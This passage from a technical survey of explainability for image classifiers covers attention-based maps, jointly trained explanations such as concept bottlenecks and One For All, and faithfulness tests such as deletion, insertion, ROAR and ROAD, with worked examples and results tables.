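A softmax turns the scores into weights aᵢ that add up to one, and the weights give the average that the classifier receives:

gₐ = Σᵢ aᵢ ℓᵢ

The weights sum to a fixed total, so a location can gain weight only if others lose some. CBAM instead uses sigmoids, which allow every location to have a high weight at once.

In the first scoring formula, the global vector adds the same number, u · g, to every score, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The map therefore depends only on how well each local vector matches the fixed vector u. Jetley and colleagues describe u as learning a general concept of "objectness". Such a map could mark whatever looks like an object, whether or not it helps to tell one class from another.

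How much a location contributed can be written out exactly in the simplest version, with attention at one layer and a linear classifier with weights w. Leaving out the constant,

logit = Σᵢ aᵢ × (w · ℓᵢ)

A location's contribution to the class logit is its attention weight multiplied by the evidence for the class there. An attention map shows only the weight. A location with a weight of 0.3 whose features give no evidence for or against the class contributes nothing to the logit but still looks bright on the map.

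On CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories, attention lowered the error of a VGG network from 30.62% to 23.19%, but it made a 164-layer ResNet 1.5 percentage points less accurate. Jetley and colleagues suggest that the ResNet's skip connections may already do a similar job.

### One map for weighting and for display

Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018) designed the *Attention Branch Network* from the start to produce an explanation. They wanted to keep the readable maps of class activation mapping (CAM) while avoiding its loss of accuracy. They split an existing CNN into a feature extractor and a "perception branch", which makes the final prediction, and attached an "attention branch" between them.

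The attention branch works much like CAM. It computes one map per class, averages each map and makes its own class prediction from the averages. A small convolution also merges the class maps into a single map M, and a sigmoid keeps its values between 0 and 1. The network then uses M to weight every feature map g before the perception branch receives it:

g′ = (1 + M) · g

Software displays the same M to the user as the explanation. Both branches predict the class, and training minimises the plain sum of their losses:

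L = L_att + L_per

In the notation for joint training, this amounts to setting λ to 1. The first loss rewards class maps that predict the label by themselves. The second affects M through the multiplication, so it rewards weights that help the final prediction. Neither loss compares the map with a region that a person has marked.

Because the weighting formula is 1 + M, features double where M is 1 and pass through unchanged where M is 0. A dark area in the map is therefore one that the network did not amplify, and the final prediction may still depend on it. Fukui and colleagues also tried multiplying by M alone, which removes the features where M is 0. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the error was 24.14% without attention, 23.28% with M and 22.82% with 1 + M, so they made 1 + M the default, although it makes the map harder to read.

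Adding an attention branch brought gains that were notable at the time. The error of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet fell from 22.19% to 21.37%, and the accuracy of a ResNet-101 at identifying car models rose from 90.2% to 97.1%. Rebuilding a VGG-16 for CAM raised its error from 26.24% to 27.42%, while adding an attention branch lowered it to 25.55%. But the branch adds extra layers and a second loss as well as a map, and these comparisons do not separate their effects.

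### Masks fitted to a frozen classifier

Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022), in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*, call their method L-CAM. Its map for class y has the same form as a class activation map:

L = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ + b

Instead of taking the weights wₖ from the classifier's last layer, L-CAM learns new ones, 2,048 of them for each class in the case of ResNet-50. Training works as follows:

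1. The frozen classifier processes an image, and its top prediction becomes the target y, even if it is wrong.
2. The module computes the map for y, and a sigmoid turns it into a mask with values between 0 and 1.
3. The mask multiplies either the image or the last feature maps.
4. The classifier processes the masked version, and the training algorithm adjusts the module's weights to lower the loss. The classifier's weights stay as they are.

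The loss has three parts:

loss = λ₁ × variation + λ₂ × average + λ₃ × cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is high if the classifier no longer gives y a high probability. The average term penalises masks that keep a lot of the image, and the variation term penalises differences between neighbouring cells. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) extends the method to feature maps from three layers and explains that cross-entropy is not enough because the easiest way to preserve a prediction is to mask nothing. How much of the image ends up bright therefore depends partly on the λ values the researchers choose.

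Both methods are post-hoc because the mask plays no part in the prediction it explains. Ntrougkas and colleagues also classify T-TAME as post-hoc. They do not compare it directly with modules trained alongside the classifier because those modules explain a different network.

A fitted mask shows a part of the image that is enough, or nearly enough, to reproduce the prediction, but the classifier may have relied on other parts too. In a photograph of two dogs, a mask that keeps only one could satisfy the loss even though both contributed to the score. ResNet-50's last-layer weights already divide the logit exactly among the cells, but L-CAM replaces them with weights chosen for another purpose.

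The masks can still reveal useful things. Gkartzonika and colleagues found that a VGG-16's maps for "rugby ball" covered the players and pitch more than the ball, and that the network misclassified images of the ball without these surroundings. L-CAM also needs only one pass through the network per image, while RISE used 4,000. When the researchers multiplied each image by its map, the network's confidence fell by an average of 13% with L-CAM, 32% with Grad-CAM and 9% with RISE. L-CAM has an advantage on this measure because its training rewards masks that preserve confidence.

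### A module that can be either

*Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2021) introduces a module that researchers can use in both ways. The module gives each of the 49 cells of the last feature maps a score, replaces positive scores with zero, and applies a softmax, so all cells with a score of zero share the highest weight. After training, the module discards all other cells, and the classifier receives the average of those that remain.

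This yes-or-no selection avoids a weakness of soft weights. Baumhauer and colleagues tested an earlier method, L2X, on photographs of cats and dogs. The classifier was 96% accurate on images with soft weights but 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on just the eight highest-ranked patches. Either much of the information had come through patches with low weights, or removing those patches produced images that the classifier could not handle. In both cases, the highest-ranked patches did not account for its performance.

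Engineers can train the new module together with the classifier's last layer, or freeze that layer and train only the module. The two versions did equally well on average. On 120 dog breeds, both were about 82.7% accurate, compared with 83.6% for the original network. If the hospital or factory then makes its predictions through the module, the selection is part of the calculation even in the frozen version, but if it keeps using the original network and only displays the selection, the map is post-hoc. The module is trained to predict the correct label, whereas L-CAM is trained to match whatever the classifier predicted.

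### The argument for attention as explanation

Baumhauer and colleagues make the argument for built-in attention most directly. They write that one must always ask how faithful a post-hoc map is to the network's calculations, whereas a built-in map is faithful "by construction", at least to some aspects of the model. Their own module supports this well, because the pooled average contains nothing from the discarded cells. However, the map shows only which cells' features entered the average, not what those features contained or which class they favoured. Each cell also draws on a wide area of the image, so the pixels under a discarded cell may have influenced its neighbours.

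Attention maps also have two practical advantages. The map is a by-product of the prediction, so it requires no gradient calculation or repeated runs. This saves a lot of computation compared with RISE, but little compared with Grad-CAM, which needs only a single backward pass. Built-in attention also often made networks more accurate, so engineers had a reason to include it even if they did not need an explanation.

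Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, state a more cautious version. They hypothesize that an explanation tends to be more faithful the more directly it is taken from the operations that carry information through the network. They call such an explanation a "native readout" and add that it need not be an exact account of causes or better than every alternative. Whether attention weights affect decisions has to be tested separately.

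Even researchers who favour attention often use another method to explain CNNs with CBAM. Jia and colleagues chose Grad-CAM as the main explanation for their network, as Woo and colleagues had done when they introduced CBAM. CBAM's maps show where each block amplified or damped its features, but both groups used gradients to find which locations supported a particular class.

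## The case for training the explanation together with the task

Neither Grad-CAM nor CBAM rewards a network for being easy to explain. Grad-CAM analyses a network whose weights are already fixed, and CBAM's modules learn from the classification loss alone. Joint training adds an explanation loss, weighted by λ, so that each update can change the network to improve its explanation. Researchers have done this in four main ways. The explanation can come from a separate head beside the classifier, or from a layer of named concepts that the network uses to make its decision. It can also be the network's own attribution map, which the extra loss corrects during training, or a map that the network outputs directly.

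### A head beside the classifier

A parallel head uses the shared encoder to predict something that a person would accept as a reason, such as a list of attributes, an outline or a sentence. For K attributes, the loss is

total = CE(y, ŷ) + λ × (1/K) Σₖ CE(aₖ, âₖ)

where CE is cross-entropy, y is the correct class, aₖ is the correct answer for attribute k, and the hats mark predictions. For an outline, the sum runs over pixels, and for a sentence it runs over words. Ras and colleagues describe an early system for bird photographs that also gives the sentence generator the class, and rewards sentences that mention what sets the species apart.

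*Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) applied this design to photographs of skin lesions with three possible diagnoses. A non-expert had sorted the images into 47 groups of lesions that looked alike. The researchers trained an AlexNet with two heads on shared convolutional layers, one to predict the diagnosis and the other to predict the group. The group serves as the explanation, since a doctor could look up the other lesions in it.

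### How much should the explanation count?

The choice of λ can determine whether training makes the network better or worse at its main task. Suppose the task loss is 0.40 and the explanation loss is 0.60, and one possible step would raise the task loss to 0.45 and lower the explanation loss to 0.40.

| | Task loss | Explanation loss | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
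| After the step | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The step raises the task loss by 0.05 and lowers the explanation loss by 0.20, so it lowers the total only if the explanation loss has a weight above 0.25. Training therefore tends towards the step at a weight of 0.5 and away from it at 0.1. If the task loss is a cross-entropy for one image, the step reduces the probability of the correct class from 67% to 64%.

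The same conflict can arise for a single weight in the encoder. Suppose the gradient with respect to that weight is 1 for the task loss and −3 for the explanation loss. At λ = 0.5 the total gradient is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so training increases the weight, which raises the task loss. At λ = 0.1 the total gradient is 0.7, so training decreases the weight. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) warns that such opposing gradients can leave a network stuck in a poor solution.

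Codella and colleagues tried nine values of λ. A network trained only to diagnose was 70.5% accurate on the 600 test images. Only one of the nine joint networks did better, with 71.5% at λ = 25, or about six more images correct. The head that predicted the group did best at λ = 1, with 44.7% against 41.1% for a network trained on groups alone, but diagnostic accuracy at that setting was only 65.4%. At λ = 500 both heads did worse than the separate networks. The paper presents joint training as an improvement on both tasks, which is true only at λ = 25.

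### Concepts on the way to the decision

A parallel head has a weakness that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out. If a doctor corrects one of its attributes, the diagnosis stays the same, because the diagnosis never depended on the attribute prediction. They place the attributes between the image and the decision instead. One part of the network, g, turns the image x into scores for named concepts, and another part, f, predicts the class from those scores alone. The joint loss is

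total = L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where cⱼ is the correct value of concept j. Engineers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer so that it has one unit per concept.

Koh and colleagues tested a concept layer on 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 with the concept layer and 0.441 without it. When they simulated a radiologist correcting two concepts per image, the error fell to about 0.3. Correcting concepts is a stronger test of an explanation than reading it, because the user can change a stated reason and see whether the answer changes.

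The weight λ matters here too. Koh and colleagues set it to 1 for the X-rays. When they lowered it to 0.01, the concept scores no longer matched the concepts well, and replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error. Even with a well-chosen λ, a concept score may contain more than its name suggests. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found extra information in jointly trained scores.

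The layer before the decision can also hold examples instead of named concepts. Ras and colleagues describe ProtoPNet, which compares patches of an image with learned prototypes and classifies the image from a weighted sum of the similarities. It then shows the user the training patches that match the prototypes.

### EAT, an early system built on attributes

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Where is the Model Looking At?*, combined parallel heads with a partial concept layer. They wanted to stop networks from classifying birds by the leaves around them and aircraft by the runway. Their framework, EAT (Explainable Attribute-based Multi-task), can be added to an existing CNN and works as follows:

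1. The shared encoder turns the image into features.
2. One head makes a preliminary class prediction from the features, while separate small classifiers predict the attributes, such as belly colour or number of engines.
3. The network converts the preliminary prediction and each attribute into vectors of equal length and stacks them. A three-layer CNN makes a second class prediction from the stack.
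4. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the two class predictions, with weights between 0.5 and 1.5.

Training minimises the cross-entropy of the final prediction and the average cross-entropy of the attributes. To explain a prediction, the software computes the gradient of the final output with respect to each attribute's vector and adds up its entries. It then writes a sentence citing the three attributes with the highest totals, for example that a bird is a common yellowthroat because it has a yellow throat, grey underparts and an all-purpose bill.

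Even this jointly trained system therefore uses a gradient calculation to select its reasons. The calculation shows how the output would respond to small changes in an attribute's vector, and Xu and colleagues describe their explanations as post-hoc. The preliminary prediction also lets the network decide without relying entirely on the attributes, so the listed attributes may account for only part of the decision.

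Xu and colleagues used three image collections: 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 attributes, 14,340 pictures of 717 kinds of scene with 102 attributes, and 1,945 aerial images of 17 aircraft types with 24 attributes. They compared each base network with the same network inside EAT. For the bird photographs, they also measured the foreground rate, which is the average Grad-CAM score of the bird pixels divided by that of the background pixels.

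| Base network | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with EAT | Foreground rate alone | Foreground rate with EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.33% | 71.05% | 3.36 | 5.27 |
| ResNet-18 | 75.35% | 77.58% | 3.44 | 5.39 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.27% | 83.96% | 3.70 | 6.04 |
| PNASNet-5 | 84.60% | 85.10% | 3.95 | 6.35 |
| DFL | 85.82% | 86.17% | 3.89 | 6.21 |

Accuracy also rose on the other two collections, for example from 42.47% to 44.98% for ResNet-50 on scenes. Gains across all 14 comparisons ranged from 0.31 to 2.72 percentage points. The consistency is encouraging, but EAT adds several classifiers as well as the attribute labels, and either could have raised accuracy. The foreground rate measures localisation, so it can't show whether the networks relied less on the background.

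The background of a photograph can contain evidence about the attributes, although Xu and colleagues argue that it contains none and that the attributes therefore direct the encoder to the object. They labelled attributes by class, so every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, whether or not the attributes are visible. If most photographs of water birds show water, then the water is evidence for any attribute that water birds tend to share. Attributes probably still help somewhat, because species with the same belly colour live in different places, which weakens the link between that colour and any one background.

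The attribute predictions averaged 91% accuracy on the birds with ResNet-50, but a classifier that always answered "no" might do about as well. The 312 yes-or-no labels fall into 28 groups, such as the possible colours of the belly. If a species has about one "yes" per group, about 91% of its labels are "no".

The explanations can help diagnose mistakes. When EAT mistook a sooty albatross for a black-footed albatross, it listed the tail, wing and bill, which look very similar in the two species. For the attribute "aspect ratio" of an aircraft's wings, the map highlighted the tail, so the network had probably not learned what the term means. The related paper *Generating Visual and Semantic Explanations with Multi-Task Network* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a user study in which people found attribute explanations helpful, though this doesn't prove that the explanations were faithful.

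### A penalty for the wrong reasons

An attribution map is itself the result of a calculation on the network's weights, so a loss can include it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked annotators' knowledge to enter training in this way. For each image, a mask A has a 1 at every pixel that should not matter and a 0 everywhere else. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, the loss for one image is

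total = CE(y, p) + λ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ)²

where x_d is the value of input d and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The penalty is zero if the gradient is zero at all the marked pixels. Because the loss already contains a gradient, each update requires the gradient of a gradient.

Ross and colleagues chose to make gradients small in irrelevant places instead of large in relevant ones, because a network that is confident about an image can have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. The penalty is also soft, so if the annotator has marked a useful pixel as irrelevant by mistake, the network can still use it, although doing so increases the loss.

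Their main image test used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% accurate on the test images. With the penalty and masks marking the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on ordinary digits. This shows that the penalty can work in easy conditions, since the network was small and had no convolutions, and the masks identified the shortcut exactly.

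Choosing λ is harder than usual in such cases. Engineers normally pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out validation images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, this favours a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until both terms are roughly equal in size, which required a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. If λ is far too high, the network learns nothing from the labels and predicts no better than chance.

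Later versions often penalise a Grad-CAM map instead of pixel gradients. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) adds a Grad-CAM term to the classification loss for diseased images on which experts have drawn boxes, and uses only the labels of all other images.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, replaced the expert with a second network, the masker. Their system, ALIGN, trains the masker and a ResNet in turns. The masker looks for a small, smooth region that keeps the probability of the correct class high when everything else is hidden, and low when the region itself is hidden. The classifier then learns to predict the label and to match its Grad-CAM map to this mask:

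total = CE + λ₃ × (difference between map and mask) + λ₄ × regularisation

The regularisation term asks for consistent predictions and maps on blends of two images from the same class.

Hong and colleagues trained on one of four photograph collections at a time and tested on the other three. ALIGN was the most accurate of the five methods in 8 of the 12 pairings of training and test collections. When trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101, it was 96.6% accurate, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary ResNet. But it was less accurate than the ordinary ResNet in the other four pairings, in one case by 7.6 points. This could happen if the masker learned from the classifier's mistakes, since no person checks whether the region it chooses contains the object.

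### One For All

All the systems so far compute the explanation alongside or before the decision, or derive it from gradients. A network can also output a map directly. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) uses a transformer that produces class scores and a score for each image patch in parallel, from the same features. *One For All* (Naouar, Vogt and colleagues, 2025), from the medical imaging conference MICCAI, links the class score more closely to the map by computing it as a sum over the map.

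Their network, OFA, is also a transformer, not a CNN. It divides an image into 196 patches and outputs two numbers for every patch and class, φ⁺ and φ⁻. φ⁺ represents what the patch adds to the class score when it is visible, and φ⁻ represents what is added in its place when it is hidden. The attribution for patch i is the difference, φᵢ = φᵢ⁺ − φᵢ⁻. To classify an image, OFA adds up the attributions for each class and applies a softmax.

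The idea comes from Shapley values in game theory. The Shapley value of a patch is the average change in the output when the patch is added to a subset of the others, taken over all possible subsets. With 196 patches there are far too many subsets to try, so OFA learns to estimate the values. Its forecast for an image in which only the patches in a set S are visible is

u(S) = softmax(Σ_{i in S} φᵢ⁺ + Σ_{i not in S} φᵢ⁻)

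Suppose there are two patches and a yes-or-no diagnosis. The first patch has φ⁺ = 2 and φ⁻ = −1, and the second has φ⁺ = 0.5 and φ⁻ = 0. With both patches visible, the forecast score is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.92. With the first patch hidden, the score is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. The score drops by 3, which is the first patch's attribution.

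Training minimises the plain sum of three losses, L = l₁ + l₂ + l₃:

- l₁ is the cross-entropy of the prediction for the full image.
- l₂ is the cross-entropy of the prediction for an image with some patches hidden. It trains the network to cope with missing patches, so that masking does not simply confuse it.
- l₃ measures the difference between the forecast made from the full image and the same sum computed from a masked image, over 32 sampled masks.

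The last term requires no annotations, because its target is the network's own behaviour. This term is also where joint training differs most from a post-hoc method. If the forecast is wrong, a post-hoc method can only change the forecast, but OFA can also change the network to make its behaviour easier to forecast.

The mathematics has a small gap because, when no patches are hidden, the forecast adds up φ⁺ alone, whereas the actual prediction adds up φ⁺ − φ⁻. The two agree only if the φ⁻ values have the same total for every class. A transformer also mixes information between patches before the final sum, so a patch's score may reflect content from elsewhere in the image. The second and third losses discourage this but do not rule it out.

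Naouar and colleagues tested OFA on nine collections of medical images. The most informative baseline is the same architecture trained with l₁ alone. They scored the explanations with symmetric relevance gain (higher is better), which ranks patches by importance, removes or adds them in that order and measures how the prediction changes.

| Images | Accuracy, l₁ only | Accuracy, OFA | Relevance gain, attention | Relevance gain, gradient | Relevance gain, OFA |
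|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 96.6% | 97.0% | −4.95 | −1.69 | 35.26 |
| Skin lesions | 90.4% | 91.6% | −8.83 | 12.16 | 22.91 |
| Retinal OCT scans | 92.8% | 92.7% | −18.35 | 43.17 | 55.32 |
| Chest X-rays | 91.7% | 91.3% | −1.31 | 1.01 | 36.22 |
| Retina photographs | 66.3% | 68.3% | 2.78 | 18.28 | 20.28 |
| Breast ultrasound | 91.0% | 88.5% | −0.04 | 19.06 | 22.15 |
| Blood cells | 99.2% | 99.2% | −7.36 | 36.45 | 65.35 |
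| Abdominal CT, coronal | 85.7% | 84.7% | 1.62 | 5.55 | 29.42 |
| Abdominal CT, sagittal | 83.8% | 83.2% | 3.23 | 9.22 | 32.37 |

Adding the explanation lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, from 88.6% for the baseline to 88.5% for OFA. A ResNet-50 averaged 80.9%, but OFA's lead over it has little to do with explanation, since the transformer with l₁ alone was just as far ahead.

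OFA's maps scored highest on all nine collections, but the only other maps tested, a plain gradient and the attention weights of the last layer, were weak competition. Naouar and colleagues did not include integrated gradients, RISE, or a separately trained Shapley explainer, which is the kind of model OFA is meant to replace. OFA's training also hides patches of the images, as the test does, so the training closely resembles the test.

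### Why change the training at all?

The best argument for joint training is that labels alone often do not determine what a network learns. Ross and colleagues showed this with tiny images that a network could classify perfectly by either of two rules, one about the colours of the corners and one about the top row. The network learned the corner rule every time they trained it, from different random starting points. When they penalised gradients at the corners, it learned the other rule. In the hospital example, a network could likewise fit the labels using either the scanner mark or the tumour, and the labels don't indicate which one the doctors want it to use.

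A post-hoc map might show that the network uses the mark, but Ross and colleagues object that such tools "cannot correct the problems they reveal". Someone then has to collect better data, as Selvaraju and colleagues did for their classifier of doctors and nurses, or change the training. If the mark is linked to the diagnosis in the same way in every available scan from that hospital, an explanation loss may be more practical than collecting better data.

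A second reason is that ordinary training may not produce a network that represents the concepts people want in an explanation, such as bone spurs. Koh and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to recover such concepts from the layers of a finished network. For birds, the classifiers got 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the concept layer. For X-rays, their correlation with the radiologists' scores was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the concept layer.

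Training with concepts may also make a network rely less on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of background in training and shuffling these pairings for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the jointly trained concept network 48.2%. They explain that a concept such as black wings occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which means the background does not predict it well. The error rate is still high, and they do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

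Explanations contain information, so a network that learns from them may need fewer images. On the X-rays, a concept network that learned the concepts first and then the grades did about as well with a quarter of the data as the ordinary network did with all of it. On the tiny images, Ross and colleagues needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy without a penalty, but fewer than 100 when they penalised every pixel except the corners.

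Finally, training on two related tasks can improve both, even if the second never feeds into the first. In the bird experiment by Koh and colleagues, a loss that made the last layer predictive of the concepts lowered the species error from 17.3% to 16.2%. Najjar and colleagues saw a similar small gain when their yield network also predicted crop type. The extra task can improve accuracy in this way without being a faithful explanation, so better accuracy is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

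### What it costs

The largest drawback that supporters acknowledge is the need for annotations. Ras and colleagues write that suitable data for text explanations is difficult and time-consuming to obtain. Najjar and colleagues give the example of a system whose training set had to include both written explanations and attention maps. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists the cost of labelling concepts in every image as the first problem of concept networks, although label-free and post-hoc versions do not need these labels.

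Annotation can take less work. Xu and colleagues labeled their aircraft in less than a day because they described 17 types instead of 1,945 images. On the tiny images, 50 annotated examples out of roughly 20,000 were enough to switch the rule, as long as every training batch included some of them. Codella and colleagues cite research in which experts often took no longer to give a label with a reason than a label alone. Koh and colleagues add that a doctor who already has to look at a scan can record a few more findings with little extra effort, whereas a new scan may require an invasive procedure.

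Automatically generated targets save labour but can be wrong. Hong and colleagues also trained their classifier to match outlines from SAM, a general-purpose program that divides images into objects. The classifier was less accurate on all four photograph collections than when it was trained without explanation targets. On LabelMe, for example, its accuracy was 77.7% instead of 80.3%. In photographs of dogs, SAM sometimes outlined the surroundings instead of the dog.

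Ras and colleagues note that joint training also takes more computing power, makes optimisation harder and requires knowledge of the field in which the network will be used. Text-generating systems sometimes produce sentences that contradict each other, which Ras and colleagues say undermines trust in them.

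## How faithfulness is measured and why the measures disagree

Most of the faithfulness scores quoted so far, including the relevance gain for One For All, come from hiding parts of an image in the order given by a map and measuring how the network's output changes. Several tests use this idea, and they often rank the same maps differently.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two most common tests in the paper that introduced RISE. The deletion test works as follows:

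1. Rank the pixels of an image from the highest to the lowest score on the map.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a constant value, such as grey, and record the probability of the class that the network originally predicted.
3. Replace the next few per cent, and continue until none of the image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

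If the pixels at the top of the ranking matter most, the probability falls early and the area is small. Suppose a network gives a scan a 0.9 probability of glioma, and a researcher removes the image in thirds. With one map, the probability falls to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Each third contributes the average of the probabilities at its two ends, so the area is

(0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.40

With another map, the probability falls to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and the area is (0.85 + 0.60 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.57. A lower area is better, so the map that scored 0.40 ranks higher on this test.

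Insertion instead starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the map's order, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image because patches on a plain background have sharp edges that can mislead the classifier. They avoided blur for deletion because a good classifier can often still recognize what a small blurred region contained.

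Neither test needs a person to mark the important region. However, both use only the ranking of the pixels, not the size of their scores. For example, integrated gradients does not score higher for producing attributions that add up to the change in output.

The area also means little without a control. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies photographs of diseased crop leaves, reports high insertion areas of 0.932 and 0.925 for two kinds of map, but adding pixels in random order gave 0.902. The network could apparently recognise most of the leaves from almost any sample of their pixels.

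Deletion and insertion can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion scores improved with sharper maps, while insertion scores improved with more diffuse ones. The paper prefers deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original, at least in the early steps. Its own method does best on deletion, while RISE does best on insertion. *AgroVisNet*, however, considers insertion more informative for its leaf images.

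### Images unlike the training data

The main flaw in both tests is that they use altered images unlike the training data. If a third of a photograph's pixels are painted grey, the score reflects both the lost evidence and the network's response to an unfamiliar kind of image. This problem led Sundararajan and colleagues to prefer axioms.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mostly because it had not been trained on such images.

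### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a classifier and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels with the average colour, starting with those the map ranks highest.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
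4. Repeat with other shares, and train several networks for each.

Under this measure, a map is better if it causes a larger drop in accuracy. The new network's training images contain grey patches throughout training, so such patches are no longer outside its training distribution.

On three large image collections, three popular methods, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass), did no better than a random ranking, and usually worse. Averaging the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image did not help, but squaring those maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, produced rankings far better than random.

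Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. A more serious problem is that ROAR tests these new networks instead of the one that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the score therefore indicates whether a method finds the dataset's key features more than whether it explains the original network.

In the hospital example, ROAR could penalise a faithful map. Suppose the classifier relies on the scanner mark and the map correctly ranks the mark first. ROAR erases the mark from every image, and the new network learns to recognise the tumour instead. If the new network is about as accurate as the original, the map gets a poor score even though it identified the feature the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until ROAR has removed every feature that carries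 the same information, so they measure accuracy at several levels of removal.

ROAR also tends to give smoother maps better scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that its own maps scored slightly below Grad-CAM's, and that smoothing them closed the gap. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested this more broadly in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* and found that blurring the maps improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, since it uses only the map itself.

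Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph, using masks that did not depend on the network. Retrained networks were still 71% accurate when the missing pixels were randomly scattered, but only 28% accurate when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a solid hole destroys more than scattered dots do.

They also prove that a map with no information about the network can get a better ROAR score than a map that has it. Suppose an image has two pixels and only the left one determines the label. A faithful map highlights whichever pixel the network uses, which for some networks is the right-hand one. A rule that always highlights the left pixel, whatever the network, gets a perfect ROAR score because the label can't be recovered once that pixel is removed.

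Hooker and colleagues observed that the squared maps tended to remove whole objects, while the methods that did badly removed more widely spread pixels. Part of the squared maps' success may therefore come from the shape of the regions they remove.

### Filling the gaps from their surroundings

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem with grey patches in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The shape of a patch can reveal the answer. Suppose a network has to classify images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the test paints it grey. A retrained network can still infer the answer from the position of the grey patch, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

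The masks can leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any of the image's colours. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. This leak may have hurt some of the methods that did worse than random in ROAR, since random masks reveal nothing about the class.

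Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in the removed pixels so that they are hard to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to detect the averaging.

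To test whether the new fill helps, Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A method that orders pixels well should do well both ways. When a constant value replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. One version of integrated gradients ranked worst of four in one removal order and best in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

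The new fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two directions, so ROAD skips it. ROAD scored one method in 33 seconds, while ROAR took over an hour. ROAD also tests the original network, which ROAR does not.

ROAD fills in removed pixels using their neighbours, so it may restore some of the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. Blurry maps also still tend to score better under ROAD. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

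### Planting the answer

Another approach is to test maps on cases where the right answer is known. Researchers put the evidence in a place they choose, train a network, and check whether the map highlights it.

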